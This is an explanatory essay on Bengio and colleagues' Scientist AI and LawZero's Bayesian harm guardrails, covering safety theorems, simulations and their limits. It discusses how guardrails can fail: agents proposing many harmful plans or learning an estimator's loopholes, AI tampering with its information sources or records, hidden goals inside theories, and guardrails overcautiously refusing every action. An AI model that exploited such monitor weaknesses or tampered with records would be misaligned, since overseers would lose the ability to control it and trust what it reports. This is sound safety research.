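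The research cycle as a whole is harder to describe as non-agentic. Bengio and colleagues explain that one could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into its next question. The research cycle does something similar over a longer period, since each result is added to the data, which serve as a memory and influence the next proposal. How much this matters depends on how much people control which experiments are run. A biologist who rejects half the proposals and designs some experiments herself limits what the loop can do. If a robot laboratory automatically ran whichever experiments scored highest, the whole system would be an agent whose goal is to gain information.

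In 2026, Bengio and colleagues responded to the objection that a competitive AI must run experiments, ask questions and adapt. They accept that the whole system may act and even be an agent, but say that the Predictor must stay free of goals and that the agency belongs in ordinary program code that people can inspect, or with the people themselves. This claim is weaker than saying that science needs no agent, and easier to defend. It leaves open how to keep the acting part safe, and they treat the design of such agents as outside the scope of their paper.

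### Tampering with the source of the information

Bengio and colleagues name a risk specific to choosing experiments, which is that the AI might tamper with the sources of its information. They give no example, but suppose a biologist wants to know whether the cells in a dish will be alive tomorrow, and the chances are even, which is one bit of uncertainty. A test today that is right 80% of the time would remove 0.28 bits. Pouring bleach into the dish would remove the whole bit without teaching anyone anything about the cells.

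Whether a system would make this mistake depends on how it calculates the gain. Pouring bleach scores highest if the system compares uncertainty before and after the experiment, but the gain is zero if it compares uncertainty before and after seeing the result, with the bleach already poured in both cases. The log ratio in the proposed estimator makes the second, safe comparison, because both of its probabilities assume that the experiment takes place. It also measures information about theories, and pouring bleach doesn't make a theory of cell growth any more certain. The danger is greater when the aim is to predict particular future events, because an experiment can alter them.

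To address this risk, they would exclude such hacking from the permitted experiments and have the AI treat its own computations as outside the imagined world in which the experiment happens. In the AI's calculations, an experiment would then gain nothing by altering the AI's code.

The imagined separation removes a reason to tamper but doesn't prevent accidents. An experiment chosen for other reasons could still affect the computer or the instruments in the real world, and the calculation would ignore this. Excluding hacking requires someone to define it, which is easy for bleach but harder for an experiment that persuades volunteers to report clearer symptoms. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that an imagined world must not contradict the data. If the imagined world has zero probability, every answer is equally correct, and the system could give any of them. As a further check, they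 would screen the proposed experiments with Scientist AI's guardrail, which blocks actions that are too likely to do harm.

A subtler worry is that a theory might itself contain a hidden goal, such as instructions to favour some outcome. The length-based prior makes longer theories less probable, and in Bengio and colleagues' example, 10 extra bits of instructions make a theory 1,024 times less probable. But this penalty applies to each theory separately, and there are up to 1,024 ways to add 10 bits, so the total probability of theories with hidden goals depends on what share of the longer theories contain them. Bengio and colleagues expect that any elaborate goal would need many more than 10 bits and would also make the theory's predictions worse, but they call for more research on this.

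### Training on results the system asked for

Bengio and colleagues (2026) forbid any training signal that rewards the Predictor for the real, predicted or desired consequences of its answers. They worry that a system trained on such a signal could learn to steer the world. But an experiment that people run because the system proposed it is a consequence of the system's output, and the purpose of the cycle is to learn from the result.

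The formal rules allow a Scientist AI to design experiments. Each training run uses a fixed dataset, so later observations of the consequences of the system's answers can enter only a larger dataset for a later run. A laboratory result would therefore be evidence for the next Predictor, and the present one could gain nothing from influencing it. Choosing experiments adaptively is also compatible with Bayes' rule. If the choice depends only on data already in the dataset, the posterior is the same as if someone had chosen the experiment at random, as long as the correct theory is among the candidates.

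Bengio and colleagues prove a safety theorem, examined in the next section, about a single Predictor with fixed data. The theorem assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the result towards harm, and they leave such attacks out of their analysis. Over a long series of runs, if each Predictor helps to choose the data for its successor, its mistakes can carry over without anyone intending it. A Predictor that gave high probability to the chemist's proportional law could keep selecting readings at 1 gram, and every later version would train on data that support the mistake. Letting people choose some experiments, or choosing some at random, would guard against this but would yield somewhat less information.

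The experiment generator raises another problem because it is scored on a predicted consequence of running the experiment. The ban covers the Predictor, so a separate generator seems to comply, and the 2025 proposal does describe a dedicated network. But if developers used one network for both jobs to save computing, the reward for informative experiments would also change the Predictor's answers, which seems to be what the ban is meant to prevent.

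Bengio and colleagues propose that networks that choose which tools to use, such as database searches or simulations, should be judged by how well they help approximate the posterior for the present data, not by their effects on the world. This rule suits simulations, which help work out what the data already imply. A laboratory experiment changes the posterior itself, so the rule would need to be extended to cover it. The obvious way to improve an experiment generator is to keep whichever version has led to the most discoveries, which would select it for its effects on the world.

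## Refusing an action when some plausible theory says it is dangerous

The guardrail that would screen Scientist AI's experiments uses the posterior predictive probability that a proposed action does harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. Bengio wants to use the same check on other AI systems, including agents with goals of their own.

Averaging over theories prevents the serious mistake of relying only on the best single theory. Under that theory, the compound's chance of harm was 1%, but the average was 8.8%, above the 5% threshold for refusing. After one positive result from test A, the average falls to 2.1%, so the compound would no longer be refused, although T3 still has a probability of 2.7% and the chance of harm under it is 40%.

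If 1,000 patients took the compound, 21 would be harmed on average. There is a 97.3% chance that about 10 would be harmed and a 2.7% chance that about 400 would. If the patients' risks were independent, at 2.1% each, the average would be the same, but 400 harmed patients would be practically impossible. An AI system repeats its decisions across many users, so its risks are more like those of 1,000 patients taking one drug.

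This doesn't by itself justify more caution than the average gives. If each harmed patient counts equally, the two situations are equally bad in expectation. The threshold can account for the size of a catastrophe. If the loss is a million times the benefit, the threshold is one in a million, and the average alone will block almost any doubtful action. A stricter rule makes sense for people who distrust the probabilities or want a guarantee about the true theory.

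### A cautious theory for independent data

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for such a guarantee. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. The highest estimate of harm on the committee can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the right member's.

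Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method has to account for both a theory's plausibility and the harm it predicts. When the observations are independent, like repeated runs of test A, the method multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that theory gives. The theory with the highest product is the cautious theory, and the guardrail uses its probability of harm instead of the average across theories.

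With enough independent data, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior. Write P for a theory's posterior and h for its probability of harm. From that point on,

P(true) × h(cautious) ≥ P(cautious) × h(cautious) ≥ P(true) × h(true).

The left inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true one. The right inequality holds because the cautious theory has the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. Dividing by P(true) shows that the probability of harm under the cautious theory is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

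The proof doesn't show how much data is enough. With less data than that, the rule can be less cautious than the posterior-weighted average chance of harm. Suppose a theory with a posterior of 99% gives a 2% chance of harm, and a theory with a posterior of 1% makes harm certain. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its chance of harm gives 0.0198 and 0.01, so the guardrail uses the first theory's 2%, while the average is about 3%.

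### A shortlist for dependent data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are not independent, and the true theory may never become the most probable. Suppose two theories are equally probable. The wrong one gives a particular first observation a 100% chance, and the true one gives it a 5% chance. After that, both predict fair coin tosses. If the observation occurs, the true theory falls from 50% to 4.8% and stays there however long the agent watches.

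Even so, the true theory's posterior is unlikely to fall very far. If T3 is true, 1 divided by its posterior starts at 5. A positive result from A, which has a 10% chance, raises this number to 37, and a negative one lowers it to 1.44, so the average afterwards is 0.1 × 37 + 0.9 × 1.44 = 5, the same as before. Bengio and colleagues compare the number to the price of a share on which nobody can expect to profit. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, a buyer could profit on average by waiting for the rise and then selling. So, with a probability of at least 95%, the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior.

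The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and shortlists each one whose posterior is at least a fraction a of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any shortlisted theory gives. If a is less than 5% of the true theory's prior, then with a probability of at least 95% the true theory stays on the list at every step, and the guardrail never underestimates the probability of harm.

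A simpler bound from the same paper multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, then divides the largest product by 5% of the true theory's prior. For the compound, this gives 0.08/0.01, or 800%, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 100%.

To protect against T3, which has a prior of 0.2, a must be just under 1%. The table shows the compound through two positive results from A.

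| Results so far | Best single theory | Average | Cautious theory | Highest on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 8.8% | 40% | 40% |
| One positive | 1% | 2.1% | 40% | 40% |
| Two positives | 1% | 1.1% | 1% | 1% |

Caution loses little when another test is easy to run. With a 5% threshold, deciding by the average permits the compound after one positive result, while the two cautious rules require a second. If the laboratory can run A only once, the cautious rules never give the compound, so they are worth 0, while deciding by the average is worth 0.44 in the units of the example. If a second free test is available, all three rules are worth 0.50, because a careful decision-maker who relies on the average would run the second test too.

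The protection can still fail. If T3 is true and the laboratory keeps repeating A, T3 has a 1.2% chance of ever dropping off the shortlist, well below the theorem's 5% bound.

A greater difficulty is that the cut-off a depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows. Under Scientist AI's prior, a theory 30 bits long starts at about one in a billion, so protecting against it requires a cut-off of about one in 21 billion. With a cut-off that low, few theories would ever be dropped from the list, and some of those that remained would probably make almost any action look dangerous.

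### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known row of ten 0s and 1s, and the machine has a hidden row of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both rows have a 1. The actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The 1,024 possible hidden rows are the theories, and they start with equal probability.

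The machine explodes and kills the agent if a reward exceeds the average reward of the best arm. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Before each pull, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a threshold. An episode ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if the machine explodes or no arm is left.

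The experiment compared four guardrails, with 10,000 episodes for each setting. One used the average, one the cautious theory and one the shortlist. The fourth used the true hidden row, which the others did not have. Even the fourth avoided all deaths only when the threshold was strict enough. At a threshold of 10%, its death rate was moderately high.

This follows from the rules of the game. The next table assumes that the best arm gives an average reward of 4 and that the agent keeps pulling the same arm.

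| Average reward of the arm | Chance of an explosion per pull | Chance of death within 25 pulls | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the best arm) | 50% | almost 100% | 8 |
| 3 | 16% | 99% | 19 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44% | 38 |
| 1 | 0.13% | 3% | 25 |
| 0 | 0.003% | 0.08% | 0 |

A 10% threshold permits the arm with a reward of 2, which carries a 44% chance of death over the episode. Forbidding that arm with a 1% threshold cuts the chance of death to 3% and the expected reward by about a third. Even when the guardrail uses the true probabilities, as it does in both cases, a threshold for each action doesn't limit the risk of a long series of actions.

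In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the simulations as consistent with the theory and notes that they use toy settings where exact Bayesian calculation is possible. The paper plots the deaths and rewards for the four guardrails but doesn't list the values.

The full guarantee can make an agent useless in this game. Suppose the agent has no data yet and, under each theory, the explosion level is the average of that theory's best arm. For any arm, one theory is that the hidden row is identical to that arm's row. Under that theory, no other arm can do better, so this arm explodes half the time. At the start, all 1,024 theories are on the shortlist for any cut-off that satisfies the theorem. The guardrail therefore refuses every arm at any threshold below 50%, and the episode ends before the first pull, with no deaths and nothing learned.

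To get started, the agent needs data that someone else collected or a looser cut-off than the theorem allows. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems.

### Comparing an answer with silence

The safety paper that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 returns to averaging over theories. Its guardrail determines whether to release an answer from the Predictor, the network that estimates probabilities. The guardrail uses a conservative threshold to allow for errors in the estimates, and does not search for the most alarming plausible theory.

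The designers first describe a harmful event in words, such as the system escaping human oversight. The guardrail then works as follows:

1. The Predictor estimates the probability of the event if the system releases the answer.
2. It estimates the probability of the same event if the system gives no answer.
3. The guardrail converts both to log-odds and subtracts the second from the first.
4. If the difference reaches the threshold, the system withholds the answer.

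Suppose the threshold corresponds to multiplying the odds of harm by 1.5.

| Chance of harm without the answer | Chance of harm with the answer | Odds multiplied by | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.1 | release |
| 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 10 | withhold |
| 40% | 45% | 1.23 | release |

The rule releases an answer that raises the probability of harm by five percentage points and withholds one that raises it by nine in a million. For rare catastrophes, this is a reasonable way to catch early signs of trouble. For common harms, a limit on the added probability would make more sense. Bengio and colleagues clip very small probabilities to avoid infinite log-odds. If the clip were at 1 in 10,000, the tenfold increase in the table would count as no change.

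As in the slot machine, small risks can accumulate. If 1,000 answers each multiply the odds of a catastrophe by 1.01, the guardrail releases all of them, but together they multiply the odds by about 21,000, which turns a chance of one in a million into 2%. The paper therefore sets a separate limit for the whole period of use, but notes that the rule for single answers doesn't guarantee that the system stays within it. One suggestion is to divide the total limit among the answers in advance.

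### What the 2026 theorem proves

Training a neural network involves chance, so the same procedure could produce different Predictors. The theorem limits the probability of getting a dangerous one. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the harmful event above the total limit, compared with never answering. This comparison uses probabilities from the exact Bayesian posterior.

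Group all possible Predictors into bands with about the same training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Training spreads its probability over the bands, and the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is an average of these shares, so it is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that chance would be at most one in a million.

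Nobody can compute either number directly, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking they are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards an answer for its consequences, so it has no signal that leads towards dangerous Predictors. They expect R to be small because a serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 risky turns with each of 100 users for such a harm to occur. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

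They say this number is only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors with a common cause could make R enormously larger. If one Predictor in 100 doesn't recognise that agreeing with a delusion is harmful, that same one in 100 may make most of the 10,000 errors at once. They concede in their appendix that the argument weakens if the harmful errors are ones that barely affect the training error.

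A Predictor could also have a simpler defect that requires no coordination. If it gives the same answer to every question about harm, it predicts the same harm whether a reply is released or withheld, so it would approve everything the chatbot wrote. Its training error would be large, but it would still count toward R, which is the largest dangerous share in any band, including those with large errors. Limiting the theorem to the bands where a finished Predictor is likely to fall would exclude this case, though the dangerous share in those bands would still be unknown.

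Researchers can test the claim that R is small by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that finds none might have missed them, so it would not establish the claim.

The theorem concerns Predictors that would steer events towards harm, and Bengio and colleagues set several other dangers aside:

- **Honest mistakes.** They exclude scattered errors that come from too little data or computing.
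- **A posterior that is itself wrong.** In the first section, a fourth theory was missing from the list, and the compound did harm 40% of the time when the honest average was 2.1%. A Predictor that reported 2.1% would count as safe.
- **The rest of the system.** They leave misuse, hostile prompts, several interacting Predictors and agents built around a Predictor to other work.

The theorem also assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk within the limit. An appendix gives a weaker result that doesn't use the argument about C. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the exact posterior.

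The 2024 bounds connect the posterior to the truth, but they assume that the posterior can be calculated exactly. The 2026 theorem connects the trained network to the exact posterior, and doesn't cover whether that posterior is right about the world.

### Uncertainty that more computing reduces

Once the prior and the data are fixed, the posterior predictive probability of harm is a definite number, like the thousandth digit of π. A Predictor may still have only an estimate of it, because calculating it exactly takes too many steps. Bengio and colleagues call this computational uncertainty. New data can change the number, but improving the estimate for the data already available requires more computation.

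Computational uncertainty comes on top of noise and epistemic uncertainty. If the laboratory testing the compound had thousands of theories and no time to average over all of them, it could only estimate the average, and it would be uncertain how accurate that estimate was.

Suppose it estimates the average by drawing 20 theories at random from the posterior after one positive result. The chance that T3 never comes up is 0.973²⁰, or 58%, and the estimate is then 1% instead of 2.1%. Small samples tend to miss theories like T3, which are improbable but predict grave harm. With 200 draws, the chance of missing T3 is 0.4%.

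One way Scientist AI answers is to sample a few possible explanations and average over them, so its estimate can differ from the exact posterior. A guardrail can allow for this error with a margin. If the estimate is almost always within one percentage point of the exact posterior and the threshold is 5%, the guardrail should permit an action only when the estimate is below 4%. Setting the margin requires knowing the size of the error, and the paper leaves measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

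A guardrail that rarely underestimates risk can also let harmful plans through if an agent proposes enough of them. If an agent tries 1,000 harmful plans, and the guardrail has a 1% chance of underestimating the risk of each enough to allow it, about ten will pass. The 2024 paper raises the worse possibility that the agent learns where the estimator's loopholes are.

### Missing theories and near-impossible questions

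Both of the 2024 guarantees require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when it is not, using a fair coin and two theories, one that gives heads a 60% chance and one that gives it 40%. Each toss multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favor of one theory or the other. After 100 tosses, a typical surplus of ten heads or ten tails leaves 98% of the probability on one of the two wrong theories. With more tosses, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

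They reply that a system able to express theories in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code could state every known scientific model. A search may still miss the right one. They also note that, for independent data, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth when the true theory is missing. The closest theory overall may still be badly wrong about a rare harm, because a rare harm contributes few observations to the comparison. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the 2024 paper, treats the possibility that the true theory is missing as a research problem that already has partial solutions.

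The proofs also assume that the theories can be put in a numbered list. In the sensor problem, the possible source positions form a continuum, so each theory has probability zero, and the bounds don't apply without changes.

A guardrail also has to make predictions about situations that have hardly ever occurred. As with the imagined worlds in the last section, the prediction is undefined if the situation has zero probability. If the probability is tiny, the prediction is defined but may come from a fringe theory. Suppose ordinary theories give a situation a probability of one in a trillion, and a fringe theory with a posterior of 1 in 10,000 gives it one in a million. Given that the situation has occurred, the fringe theory has 99% of the probability, so it almost entirely determines the guardrail's prediction.

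The 2026 design avoids part of this problem. It treats the release of an answer as an intervention, so the calculation sets the action directly and doesn't count it as evidence about the past. An unusual action therefore doesn't make strange theories more probable, but an unusual background still can. The accuracy argument covers typical questions, so answers to rare ones may still be overconfident, and a dangerous plan may well be one that nobody has tried before.

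### Who defines harm, and whether refusing is safe

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of harmful event to people. They say that finding a definition that withstands optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem alone, but that an imperfect definition is good enough for a guardrail. The posterior can also assign probability to several readings of the same definition. If there is a 30% chance that "injury" includes temporary hearing loss, and an action has a 10% chance of harm on that reading and 1% on the narrower one, the average chance of harm is 3.7%.

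That method suits ambiguous wording better than disagreement. A company and its neighbours may understand a definition of pollution in the same way and still disagree about how much is acceptable, and no data will settle that. The 5% threshold for the compound came from one patient's benefit and loss, but the designers of an AI system would set its thresholds even though other people may bear much of the harm. The 2026 paper lets the designers choose the total limit on risk and doesn't recommend a value. It notes that a lower limit allows less risk from the Predictors that count as safe, but usually makes more Predictors count as dangerous, which may weaken the theorem's guarantee.

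Harm also has to appear in the data. The 2024 paper compares two theories, one about actual harm and one about recorded harm. They predict the same data until someone tampers with the records, after which the data favour the theory about recorded harm. The remedy is to count tampering itself as harm and avoid the first instance, since the data cannot be trusted afterwards.

The comparison with silence assumes that silence is the cautious choice. This is reasonable if nothing happens without an answer, but in a hurricane evacuation or with a patient in crisis, withholding advice may be more dangerous. The rule partly allows for this, because it always releases an answer that lowers the odds of the harmful event. But it covers only the event that the designers named. If that event is an overdose, a guardrail may withhold dosing advice without counting the patients who then go untreated.

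Stopping can be dangerous for agents too. A car that refuses every manoeuvre in fast traffic is unsafe, so an agent needs a sensible fallback, such as pulling over. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis of the threshold.

No training method can prevent people from building an agent around an honest Predictor. The forum post calls this a problem of governance.

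### What LawZero had built by late 2026

By late 2026, LawZero had a theory, a formal safety case and plans for a product. Be Giant reported on 10 November that the organisation would demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first is to be a guardrail that monitors systems such as Claude and Gemini, estimates the probability that an action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also describes the immediate goal as a tool that attaches to existing models.

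In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI at scale. The safety paper from the same month specifies what the data preparation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. The prepared data must distinguish established facts from claims that somebody made, which requires rewriting the raw text. The plan is to train the Predictor from scratch, though the paper suggests that experiments with an adapted language model could provide early evidence.

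The safety case paper argues that the training constraints meant to make the Predictor accurate also make coordinated deception unlikely. This is narrower than LawZero's claim that the safety case shows no trade-off between accuracy and safety. A guardrail built on an accurate Predictor would still refuse some safe actions, and how many would depend on its threshold.
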